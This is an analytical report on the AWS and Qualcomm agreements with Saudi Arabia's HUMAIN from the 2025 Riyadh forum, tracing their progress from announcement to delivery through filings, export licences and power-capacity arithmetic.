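# Agreements between HUMAIN and Amazon Web Services, Qualcomm and other US technology companies at the 2025 Saudi-US Investment Forum

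## The Riyadh forum, HUMAIN and the steps from announcement to delivery

On 13 May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia, several US technology companies announced agreements with HUMAIN, an artificial intelligence company that the Saudi state had launched the day before. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and HUMAIN announced a plan to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" of data centres in the kingdom. Qualcomm, a chip designer best known for phone processors, signed a memorandum of understanding, a document recording what the parties intend to do. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD announced supply deals on a larger scale. Some of these agreements were much more binding than others, and most of that difference was not visible in the headline sums.

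The Saudi-US Investment Forum was a one-day meeting at the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center in Riyadh. *Slew of deals highlight a renewed and reinforced Saudi-US partnership* (Dajani, 2025) listed executives from Amazon, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Tesla, BlackRock and Citi among the guests, along with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and several of his ministers. Panels also covered energy, banking, health care and tourism, but most of the news was about AI. Both governments had reason to want large investment figures that day. In a January phone call, the crown prince had promised Trump $600 billion of Saudi investment, and Trump was now seeking $400 billion more, as Goldman reported in *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (2025).

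### HUMAIN and what each side wanted

HUMAIN was founded by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that invests Saudi Arabia's oil profits and holds more than $900 billion. Tareq Amin is the chief executive. The company builds data centres, sells computing power from them through a cloud service, and develops AI models, particularly Arabic-language ones.

HUMAIN's exact ownership in late 2026 is a little unclear. In September, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) described the company as "PIF-owned". Two months later, Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reported that Aramco, the state oil company, owned 49% of it. Both can be right if the PIF kept the majority, and the Saudi state controls HUMAIN either way.

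The American companies wanted capital and electricity. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were all looking for rich investors to help pay for research and data centres, Goldman reported, and Saudi Arabia could offer money, energy and quick permits all at once. Chip companies stood to gain a new customer backed by state money. There were also political reasons for the deals. OpenAI had argued in January 2025 that Gulf capital would go to China if it did not go into US technology, and the US government preferred Saudi Arabia to use American systems rather than Chinese ones.

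HUMAIN had the money but not the chips. Vision 2030, the Saudi plan to depend less on oil, requires new sources of income, and the government hopes computing will be one. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told Goldman that the Saudis "really believe the promises of Silicon Valley executives" that early investment will bring in sizable non-oil revenue. According to Dajani, HUMAIN also wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor, which helps to explain why it made a deal with Qualcomm alongside the much bigger one with Nvidia. That caution looked sensible by November 2026, when *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that turmoil at Nvidia threatened to complicate Gulf plans that rely heavily on its chips.

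An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models; Nvidia's are still called graphics processing units, or GPUs. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. An edge device is a computer near the user, such as a phone, laptop or industrial sensor, that runs AI without a distant data centre. The industry commonly measures a data centre's size by the electrical power it can supply to its equipment, in megawatts.

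Megawatts convert only roughly into chips. In EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), 14 megawatts correspond to about 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or around 430 per megawatt, and 70 megawatts to about 21,000 of the later Vera Rubin GPUs, or around 300 per megawatt.

### From announcement to operation

A deal of this kind passes through roughly seven steps before anyone can use the computers.

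| Step | What it obliges the parties to do | Public trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced plan | Nothing | Press release or speech |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nothing beyond side terms such as confidentiality | Press release; the text itself seldom appears |
| Definitive agreement | Build, supply or pay on fixed terms, often once certain conditions hold | Sometimes a securities filing, otherwise a press release |
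| Purchase order | The supplier must deliver stated goods and the customer must pay for them | Rarely public; may surface in the supplier's reported orders |
| US export licence | Nobody has to trade, but an exporter that ships must keep to the quantity and conditions | Usually none, because US law keeps licensing records confidential |
| Delivery | The customer must pay what is still due | Revenue in the supplier's accounts, company statements |
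| Operation | The operator must serve the customers it has signed | Named customers, services on sale, a working grid connection |

The order of these steps is not strict. Companies can sign a definitive agreement that takes effect only if a licence follows, and builders can break ground before anyone orders chips. MEED reports that HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. But the cloud provider Nebius, the intended anchor customer for half of that first phase, has signed only a preliminary framework agreement, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

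Announced plans are the hardest to hold companies to, partly because companies keep announcing new ones. In May 2025 Nvidia described up to 500 megawatts of HUMAIN data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GPUs. In November 2025 HUMAIN announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs or other AI infrastructure technologies across Saudi Arabia and the United States. The 84-megawatt expansion followed in October 2026, and HUMAIN did not disclose whether it counted towards the earlier targets or added to them. EconoTimes noted that HUMAIN also gave no contract value or financing terms. The larger Vera Rubin part of the expansion was still subject to final agreements. Adding these figures together may count the same chips two or three times.

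A memorandum is often only a small step up from this, but the parties have at least agreed on a text. Its commercial terms (how many chips, at what price, by when) are usually a statement of intent that either side can drop without paying damages. Other clauses can be binding, such as a duty to keep shared information confidential, a choice of governing law, or sometimes a promise not to negotiate with a rival for a few months. The document's title does not settle whether it is binding, since a court would look at the wording and at what the parties meant by it.

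One of HUMAIN's financing deals was much smaller as a contract than as a framework. At Davos in January 2026, HUMAIN and Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund signed a non-binding framework for up to 4.5 billion riyals (about $1.2 billion). On 8 November they signed loan agreements for up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), a little over half that amount. The rest may have been dropped or only delayed. According to Nexithon Technologies, up to 1.1 billion riyals of the loans is for GPUs drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to 1.4 billion is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve a full gigawatt. The loan figures are limits on what HUMAIN may borrow, not amounts it has spent.

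### The securities-filing test

US securities filings give outsiders a fairly clear way to tell whether a company has signed a definitive agreement. A company that reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events. Item 1.01 of the form covers "material definitive agreements" made outside the ordinary course of business. The SEC defines these as agreements that create enforceable obligations or rights of material importance to the company, even if they are subject to conditions. The definition excludes purely non-binding memoranda, so an Item 1.01 filing about a HUMAIN deal would be strong evidence of a binding contract. An Item 8.01 filing would be weaker evidence, because companies can use that item to report anything else they think investors would like to know, including memoranda.

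A missing filing proves much less, and for Amazon it proves almost nothing, because AWS could have signed a binding contract with HUMAIN without having to file anything. Building data centres and selling cloud services is AWS's ordinary business, and contracts that ordinarily accompany a company's business are exempt, with a few exceptions. One exception is a contract to buy or sell property, plant or equipment for more than 15% of the company's fixed assets. Amazon reported about $253 billion of property and equipment at the end of 2024, which puts that threshold near $38 billion. The entire $5 billion plan, whose cost HUMAIN was to share, is about an eighth of that threshold and less than 1% of Amazon's 2024 sales of $638 billion.

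Qualcomm is smaller, with about $39 billion of revenue in its 2024 financial year, so an outsider can infer slightly more from the lack of a filing. But selling chips is Qualcomm's ordinary business too, so it would have to report a supply contract under Item 1.01 only in special cases, such as when its business depended substantially on that contract. HUMAIN has no US-listed shares and makes no such filings.

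### The export licence

Even with a firm contract, an exporter needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, to ship advanced accelerators from the United States to Saudi Arabia. The US government extended its licence requirement for these chips to Saudi Arabia in 2023.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip exports. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the day of the Riyadh forum, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

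The timing of the withdrawal made its legal effect easy to overstate. Goldman wrote that Trump had that day granted HUMAIN increased access to advanced US chips, and Dajani wrote that American suppliers had received clearance to pursue Saudi partnerships. Both were right about the direction of policy, but the withdrawal only removed a rule that companies did not yet have to follow, and it left the older licence requirement in place. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the bureau said that a worldwide licence requirement still existed, but that officials were enforcing it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Saudi Arabia is in one of those country groups, D:4, a list drawn up over missile technology.

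HUMAIN's own approval took another six months. In November 2025 the crown prince visited Washington, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership*, the memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting US technology. The chip approval followed on 19 November (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Under the terms in the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, HUMAIN and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish those requirements, and the bureau was still "engaging with the companies" about them.

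At the Blackwell Ultra ratio of about 430 chips per megawatt, 35,000 chips would use about 80 megawatts. That is roughly a sixth of the 500 megawatts that Nvidia and HUMAIN announced in May, so the full plan would need further approvals. The phrase "the equivalent of" seems to leave room for chips from other makers, such as Qualcomm. The approval is for HUMAIN, so AWS would presumably need its own permission to ship accelerators to a Saudi site that it ran itself.

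Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) lists the approval as in force, with no revocation date. From 10 July 2026, UAE government agencies and approved companies, including some American AI firms with subsidiaries there, could receive advanced chips without a licence. That rule changed only the UAE's status and gave HUMAIN no comparable benefit.

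The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule keeps the existing licence requirements and adds five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the requirement for country group D:4 still applies, so HUMAIN's suppliers still needed licences in late 2026.

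HUMAIN's choice of customers also matters under the same rule. Exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips reach that threshold, and fewer of the newer ones would, so a single mid-sized Chinese customer could put a Saudi data centre above it. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports.

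## Amazon Web Services and the AI Zone

AWS and HUMAIN have published nothing to show that their AI Zone has moved past the first of those steps, an announced plan. They have announced it three times, measuring it first in dollars, then in chips, then in megawatts, so it is hard to tell whether the project has grown or shrunk.

| Announcement | Size of the AI Zone | Place and date | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
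| 13 May 2025 | None given | Saudi Arabia, no date | More than $5 billion from both companies |
| 19 November 2025 | Up to 150,000 accelerators | Riyadh, no date | The May sum, restated |
| 31 August 2026 | Up to 50 megawatts | Saudi Arabia, by 2028 | None given for the AI Zone |

### The May 2025 plan

In Amazon's press release for the Riyadh forum, AWS and HUMAIN "announced plans to invest $5 billion-plus", under a subheading about a "joint investment". The money was for AI infrastructure, AWS services and training. The companies did not say how much would go to each use or how much each company would contribute, and they gave no timetable or number of chips. They also did not mention a memorandum or a contract, so it is unclear from the release whether they had signed anything.

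It is odd to count "AWS services" as an investment. If HUMAIN rents cloud services from AWS, the payments are a running cost for HUMAIN and revenue for AWS. As the release is written, part of the $5 billion could be money HUMAIN would spend as AWS's customer.

HUMAIN and AWS planned to give the AI Zone its own AWS servers, connected by networks fast enough for many chips to work on one model. Customers there would be able to use Amazon Bedrock, which rents out AI models from several developers; SageMaker, a set of tools for building and training models; and an assistant called Amazon Q.

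HUMAIN and AWS also said they would develop a marketplace where the Saudi government could find, install and manage AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They intended to support Arabic language models, including HUMAIN's ALLaM, and to help Saudi startups. AWS would work with the PIF to train 100,000 Saudi citizens in cloud computing and generative AI, and would also train 10,000 women in cloud basics.

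In the release, AWS "committed" to a number only for training. The release uses weaker words for the other items: "plan" for the companies' investment and "intends" for the collaboration's help with Arabic models. Much of the training was not new, because the May 2025 commitment expanded two schemes that Amazon had announced in March 2024. Those schemes aimed to train more than 30,000 Saudis through its Amazon Academy and up to 4,000 women through a separate programme.

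By August 2026 the wording on training had softened slightly, with Amazon "aiming" to train over 100,000 Saudis and training "up to" 10,000 women. Amazon reported having reached more than 680,000 people, a figure that covers the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey, not Saudi Arabia alone. ALLaM was to appear on Bedrock "soon". The August statement did not mention the government marketplace, which the companies had promised again in November 2025.

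### The AWS Region is a separate project

AWS has a separate Saudi project that costs almost the same. In March 2024, more than a year before HUMAIN existed, Amazon announced that AWS would open a Region in the kingdom in 2026 and planned to invest more than $5.3 billion there. A Region is a group of data centres for general cloud computing, which includes storage, databases and ordinary business software as well as AI. The Saudi Region will start with three Availability Zones, which are sites with their own power and cooling, far enough apart that a failure at one should not take down the others. It is meant for organisations that must keep their data inside the country or prefer to do so.

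The Region is AWS's own project, and its announcement mentioned no HUMAIN funding. In the May 2025 release, the companies described the AI Zone as an "additional investment", so the two sums do not overlap. The headline of Rijo (2026), *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*, mistakenly attaches the Region's price to the AI Zone.

In August 2026 Amazon described the Region as "on track to launch in December 2026". No report of its opening had appeared by 5 December, though AWS still had most of the month to launch it. An opening would be good evidence that AWS can deliver a large project in Saudi Arabia, but it would not add any accelerators to the AI Zone.

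### 150,000 accelerators, and the origin of "100 megawatts"

At the Washington forum on 19 November 2025, the companies announced that the AI Zone would be a facility in Riyadh. They planned to "provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI accelerators" there, according to Amazon's release, using Nvidia's GB300 and AWS's Trainium chips. They did not say how many of each they would use or when they would deploy them. That maximum is more than four times the GB300-equivalent allowance that the Commerce Department approved for HUMAIN the same day.

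AWS also became HUMAIN's "preferred AI partner globally", a phrase the companies did not define. The phrase cannot mean an exclusive partnership, because HUMAIN announced data-centre projects with xAI and with AMD and Cisco at the same forum. HUMAIN would also join AWS's Solution Provider Program, which would let it resell AWS services. Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, said the partnership had a "groundbreaking commercial model" but did not describe the model.

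The November release gives no megawatt figure for the site, only Amin's remark that it was the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey". Many reports of the day put its capacity at 100 megawatts. Invezz (2025) and an article on SemiWiki both attributed that number, and the phrase "with a gigawatt ambition and counting", to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

Huang probably did not give the figures of 100 megawatts for HUMAIN's first phase and 1 gigawatt "and rising" for its goal. In *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang discuss* (2025), Wallstreetcn's transcript of his session with Musk, Huang mentions working with AWS and breaks off, and the host then cites the figures while congratulating HUMAIN. Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, chaired the session, according to his ministry's account, MCIT's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies*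 (2025).

The transcript is imperfect evidence because someone seems to have translated it into Chinese and back (HUMAIN appears as "Humane"), and a transcriber can mix up speakers. But *MBS' visit heralds in tech deals* (Jones, 2025), published that afternoon, also attributed the figures to the Saudi minister. The "100 megawatts" figure therefore most likely began as a Saudi official's remark on stage. Neither the AWS release nor the ministry's own written account included it.

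### HUMAIN ONE and the 50-megawatt figure

Under the next agreement, which HUMAIN announced on 4 May 2026, the company would offer HUMAIN ONE through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software (HUMAIN, 2026). HUMAIN ONE is a set of tools for building AI agents, testing them, monitoring them for security problems and feeding them data. HUMAIN calls it an operating system, but it is not one in the sense that Windows is.

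HUMAIN gave no price, sales target or customer names. It repeated the $5 billion "joint plan" and presented the software deal as progress on the partnership. But the deal hardly depends on the AI Zone, because HUMAIN ONE would run in AWS data centres worldwide. By August the companies were mentioning only one component, the data platform HUMAIN Fabric, in connection with AWS Marketplace.

The AI Zone came up again at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, on Monday 31 August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026). Amazon said in a statement that AWS and HUMAIN would make "up to 50 megawatts" available there by 2028, the first date given for the site. It again promised Trainium chips, but referred to "the latest NVIDIA AI infrastructure" instead of naming the GB300. It no longer mentioned the 150,000 accelerators or the $5 billion.

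### Who pays the $5 billion

Neither company has disclosed its share. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية .. ومنطقة سحابية في ديسمبر* (2026) assigned the whole sum to AWS. Its headline figure of $10.3 billion for Amazon's investment in Saudi Arabia combines $5.3 billion for the Region with $5 billion for the AI Zone, and counts all of it as AWS's own capital investment. The newspaper attributed the total to Madhavi Reddy, who runs AWS in the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey, but did not quote her directly on it.

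The companies' own wording suggests that AWS is not paying the full $5 billion. HUMAIN was still describing the $5 billion as a joint plan in May 2026. In the November release, Tanuja Randery, AWS's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, talked of combining HUMAIN's "local expertise and investment" with AWS technology.

Her remark fits AI Factories, a product AWS launched in December 2025, in which the customer provides the building and electricity and AWS installs and runs the computers. AWS gave the HUMAIN project as an example. Under this arrangement, HUMAIN would pay for the data centre, and AWS would presumably buy much of the equipment and earn the money back in fees from HUMAIN or the site's users. This is an inference from a general product description, and the actual terms could be quite different. For example, if HUMAIN guaranteed to rent most of the capacity, AWS could put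 up nearly all the money at first and still carry little of the risk.

### How many chips 50 megawatts can run

The November and August figures are inconsistent. Fifty megawatts shared among 150,000 accelerators is about 333 watts each, roughly what a graphics card in a gaming PC uses.

Nvidia rates the GPU in a GB300 system at up to 1,400 watts, more than four times the 333 watts available per chip. AWS's usual public specifications for Trainium do not include a wattage, but outside estimates are around 500 watts for Trainium2 and around 1,000 for Trainium3. Even the lowest-power chip of the three would therefore exceed 333 watts, without counting the power used by servers, network switches and cooling pumps.

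For comparison, HUMAIN planned to run 18,000 Nvidia chips in its first 50-megawatt data centre, EnterpriseAM reported, and Nvidia identified the first 18,000 as GB300s. That comes to about 2,800 watts per chip, twice the GPU's own rating. The other half goes to ordinary processors, networking, cooling, losses in the power supply and probably some spare capacity.

The table below gives the same calculation for other chips. The rows for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin use HUMAIN's October 2026 expansion, as EconoTimes reported it. The row for Japan uses a 140-megawatt site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, described in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026). The two Trainium rows double the chip's estimated wattage, which is crude, so they could easily be off by a third.

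| Accelerator | Site power per chip (watts) | Chips that 50 megawatts could run | Megawatts for 150,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300, HUMAIN's first site | 2,800 | 18,000 | 420 |
| Blackwell Ultra, HUMAIN's 2026 plan | 2,300 | 21,000 | 350 |
| Vera Rubin, HUMAIN's 2026 plan | 3,300 | 15,000 | 500 |
| Rubin, Japanese site | 5,100 | 10,000 | 760 |
| Trainium2, estimate | 1,000 | 50,000 | 150 |
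| Trainium3, estimate | 2,000 | 25,000 | 300 |

If AWS split the 50 megawatts evenly between GB300 and Trainium2 chips, it could run about 9,000 GB300s and 25,000 Trainium2s, or 34,000 chips in total. That is less than a quarter of 150,000. A site that opens in 2028 would probably use newer chips, which do far more work but need more power each, so the real number could well be lower.

Alswaha's 100 megawatts would not have been enough for the 150,000 accelerators either. It allows 667 watts for each, which might just cover a Trainium2 chip but not the equipment around it. With the chips on sale in November 2025, the accelerators would have needed between 150 and 420 megawatts, depending on the mix. They must always have been planned for a later stage, between the 100-megawatt start and the gigawatt goal.

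### A first phase or a smaller plan

No plausible difference in how the companies defined their figures is big enough to explain the discrepancy. If the 50 megawatts covers only the computing equipment and not cooling, the site could hold perhaps a third more chips. A Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon, so counting each piece as an accelerator would turn 75,000 GPUs into 150,000 accelerators. But 50 megawatts would still provide only 667 watts per GPU, less than half its rated draw.

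The 50 megawatts is more likely a first phase. It has a date, which the 150,000 accelerators never had, and Amin had called the AI Zone a beginning. Two days after the LEAP announcement, Al-Eqtisadiah listed both figures in the same sentence as parts of a single plan. AWS may still have stood by the larger number, or a reporter may have copied it from the November release. However, neither company used the words "first phase" in August, and the first phase that Alswaha described in November was twice the size.

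The evidence for a smaller plan is mostly that figures are missing. The August statement gave the Region's budget, the training numbers and the names of several customers, but omitted the AI Zone's budget and chip count. In *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), Alswaha's ministry, MCIT, repeated the 50-megawatt figure without explaining what had happened to his figure of 100. However, nobody announced a cut, and a company can leave a number out of a press statement for many reasons.

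The budget can be used as a rough check on the planned capacity. Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including chips. At that rate, 50 megawatts would cost $2.5 billion to $3 billion, and 100 megawatts $5 billion to $6 billion. The original sum looks closer to Alswaha's first phase than to the August figure, though part of it was for services and training, and Trainium chips should cost AWS less than Nvidia's. It would have been far too small to pay for 150,000 GB300s, which would cost more than $20 billion.

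AWS and HUMAIN now expect to have, by 2028, at most about a third of the power that 150,000 accelerators would need, and perhaps only an eighth. They have not said whether the rest is delayed or cancelled. Because the capacity figure has a date attached, it probably describes a first phase, but later phases with no date or budget should be given little weight.

### The unnamed American customer

The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that HUMAIN's October 2026 expansion with Nvidia includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer. That customer might be AWS, which also has a 50-megawatt plan with HUMAIN and wants Nvidia's latest chips. HUMAIN (2025) had also named AWS in the title of its November announcement of up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs, so some of the AI Zone's chips may count towards that total.

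No source identifies the customer as AWS, and the known details differ from those of the AI Zone. According to EconoTimes, the capacity consists of Vera Rubin systems with a target date of June 2027, whereas the AI Zone would mix Nvidia chips with Trainium and has a deadline of 2028. Musk's xAI fits at least as well. It is also American, its Saudi data centre would also use Nvidia chips, and Jones reported that it would start at 50 megawatts. Telecompaper reported that the Amsterdam company Nebius would also take up to 50 megawatts, at Oxagon. Fifty megawatts seems to be a common size for a HUMAIN deal, so the capacity alone is not enough to identify the customer.

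## Qualcomm's memorandum on data-centre and edge chips

Qualcomm's agreement with HUMAIN was even vaguer than Amazon's. Qualcomm announced that the two companies had signed a memorandum of understanding on 13 May 2025 "with the intent to enter a strategic collaboration", whereas AWS did not say it had signed anything. Qualcomm and HUMAIN gave no sum, quantity of chips or dates.

The companies listed four things they intended to do:

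- build data centres in Saudi Arabia that run AI models for local and foreign customers on Qualcomm's chips
- develop and supply Qualcomm server processors and AI chips for HUMAIN's cloud
- increase the use of HUMAIN's cloud through devices with Qualcomm's Snapdragon processors (mostly phones and laptops) and Dragonwing processors (mostly industrial equipment)
- put HUMAIN's Arabic language models, ALLaM, on those devices

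They also announced a plan with the Saudi communications ministry for a Qualcomm Design Center in the kingdom, along with training and startup schemes for chip engineers.

### How hybrid AI divides the work

Qualcomm calls this combination of devices and data centres "hybrid" AI. When someone asks a laptop to summarise a contract, the laptop does the job itself if the model stored on it is good enough. The contract then never leaves the machine, there is no network delay, and nobody pays for time in a data centre. If the request needs a bigger model, the laptop sends it to the data centre and displays the answer. The two can also share a job. For example, the laptop might turn speech into text and send only the text to the data centre.

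Memory largely determines which jobs run on edge devices and which run in data centres. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits easily on a laptop. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at the same compression, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Qualcomm's new data-centre accelerator, the AI200, supports 768 gigabytes per card, according to WebWire's *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*.

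The AI200 uses LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. LPDDR is cheaper than the memory on Nvidia's big accelerators but much slower. This is a drawback because a chip running a language model has to fetch a large part of the model from memory for every word it generates. The next chip, the AI250, should narrow the speed gap with a new memory design.

### Why Qualcomm wanted a data-centre customer

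Qualcomm had already failed once in the data-centre chip market. It launched a server processor called Centriq in late 2017 and had largely given up on it by the end of 2018. In 2021 it bought Nuvia, a startup founded to design server processors, for about $1.4 billion, but first used Nuvia's work in laptop and phone chips.

That left Qualcomm dependent on phones, which still brought in $5.1 billion of its $8.5 billion in chip revenue in the quarter to June 2026, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026). Apple, one of its largest customers, was also leaving. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that Qualcomm would receive about $7.5 billion in revenue from Apple in the 2026 financial year and lose most of it in 2027. Akash Palkhiwala, Qualcomm's finance chief, called that a fair estimate.

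Newcomers to data-centre chips have trouble finding a first big customer because buyers prefer hardware that others have already tested at scale. HUMAIN was willing to take that role publicly, and Qualcomm named it as the first customer for the AI200 when it unveiled the chip on 27 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Soars After Taking Aim at Nvidia With New AI Chips* (2025) reported that Qualcomm's shares then rose to their highest price in 15 months. Investors learned about the chips and the customer on the same day, so HUMAIN's effect on the share price cannot be separated from that of the chips.

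### The 200-megawatt target

The October announcement gave the product, quantity and start date that the memorandum lacked. Qualcomm said HUMAIN "is targeting 200 megawatts starting in 2026" of AI200 and AI250 racks. A rack is a cabinet of servers that a data centre installs as one unit.

HUMAIN was only "targeting" 200 megawatts, with no commitment from Qualcomm to supply that capacity or from HUMAIN to buy it. The companies gave a 2026 start date but no completion date, so HUMAIN could install a single rack in December 2026 and still be on schedule. Some coverage treated 2026 as the deadline. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*, for example, gave the target as 200 megawatts during 2026.

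There may be a contract behind the target. The law firm Covington announced that five of its lawyers had advised Qualcomm on the "transaction", which suggests that the companies negotiated a substantial document in October. But Covington gave no terms, and lawyers also work on framework agreements that do not oblige anyone to buy anything.

Qualcomm said each of the new racks draws 160 kilowatts. Two hundred megawatts would therefore run 1,250 racks, or about 1,000 if that power also has to cover cooling and electrical losses.

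That would be a very large order for Qualcomm. Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so 200 megawatts would cost $10 billion to $12 billion. Qualcomm would receive much less, because Huang's figure covers more than the chips and Qualcomm is trying to undercut Nvidia. But even a quarter of that would be $2.5 billion to $3 billion, at least half of what Qualcomm hopes to earn from all its data-centre customers in its 2027 financial year.

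HUMAIN would presumably need US export approval for these racks too. The number that would fit within its November 2025 allowance depends on how the Commerce Department compares Qualcomm's chips with Nvidia's.

### The delivery of 1,024 older accelerators

Middle East AI News reported that by early 2026 HUMAIN had taken delivery of racks containing 1,024 Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 accelerators and was installing them as the first phase of the data centre. This was not the hardware in the target, as the Cloud AI 100 is the generation before the AI200. The article's specifications are for the Ultra version, which Qualcomm introduced in 2023.

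Qualcomm rates an Ultra card at 150 watts, so 1,024 of them draw about 154 kilowatts. That is slightly less than one AI200 rack draws, and about 0.08% of 200 megawatts. Doubling the power to allow for servers, networking and cooling gives less than 0.2%. The same 154 kilowatts would power about 110 Nvidia GB300 chips, and HUMAIN's first order from Nvidia was for 18,000.

The real figure could be even lower, because each Ultra card carries four chips. If the 1,024 "accelerators" were chips, HUMAIN received only 256 cards.

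Even so, the article described this first phase as one of the largest Qualcomm installations in the world, mainly because Qualcomm had sold so little to data centres, not because HUMAIN's purchase was large. The delivery is still the firmest result of the memorandum, since the racks were built, shipped to Saudi Arabia and handed over. The public record shows no comparable delivery for the AI Zone.

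### Adobe's captioning work

Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, was to be the data centre's first customer. When HUMAIN, Adobe and Qualcomm announced their collaboration at the Washington forum in November 2025, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said HUMAIN "can deploy" AI models on the AI200 and AI250, according to Adobe (2025).

The next news, nine months later at the LEAP conference, was that Adobe would move its "regional AI data captioning workloads" to HUMAIN's data centre, according to Qualcomm's *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads onto HUMAIN* (2026). Captioning here probably means having a model write descriptions of images or video, which can help to train other models or make files searchable. The work suits a new data centre because a delay of a few minutes rarely matters and Adobe could run it elsewhere if something broke.

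Adobe is a named customer with a specific task, which is better evidence than another target. But the companies gave no volume, price or contract length, and they described the move partly in the future tense, so it is unclear how much Adobe was running there by the end of August.

They also described the chips Adobe would use only as "Qualcomm Dragonfly" accelerators, without naming the model. Qualcomm now uses the Dragonfly brand for the AI200, so HUMAIN may have had early AI200 racks by then, but the older cards seem more likely. Eleven weeks later, on 17 November 2026, Qualcomm announced that "select customers" could evaluate the AI200 through Cirrascale, an American cloud company, according to WebWire. The arrangement was mainly for benchmarks and trial projects, though customers could move on to production use. A chip at that stage could still reach HUMAIN before the end of 2026, but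 probably not in hundreds of racks.

### Purchase orders from other customers

In November 2025 Amon expected HUMAIN to speed up Qualcomm's entry into the data-centre market. Revenue from that market was due to start growing in the 2028 financial year, but the HUMAIN deal would probably bring some of it forward to 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon*.

The revenue moved forward to 2027, but mostly because of other customers. In July 2026 Palkhiwala told analysts on a call that Qualcomm had purchase orders from two "global scale hyperscalers" (very large cloud companies) for chips designed to their specifications. Production of the silicon wafers had started, and the first revenue was due in the quarter ending in December. HUMAIN does not appear in the LSEG transcript of the call.

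Qualcomm cited orders, a production start and a quarter in which it would book revenue for the two cloud companies, but for HUMAIN it has cited only a number of megawatts and a starting year. Analysts on that call were pressing for evidence that the data-centre business was real, and one asked about customers beyond the first two. A firm order for 1,250 racks would have been strong evidence, but Amon instead said that many potential customers wanted to see working chips before they decided.

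HUMAIN may still have placed an order. Palkhiwala said the first data-centre revenue would come "mostly" from the custom chips, so some could come from smaller buyers. Qualcomm also planned to start selling accelerators in the 2027 financial year, so a HUMAIN order might come later that year.

Qualcomm did not name the two cloud companies. One could be Amazon, with which it announced a data-centre collaboration in September 2026. If so, Qualcomm now has larger confirmed orders from Amazon than from HUMAIN.

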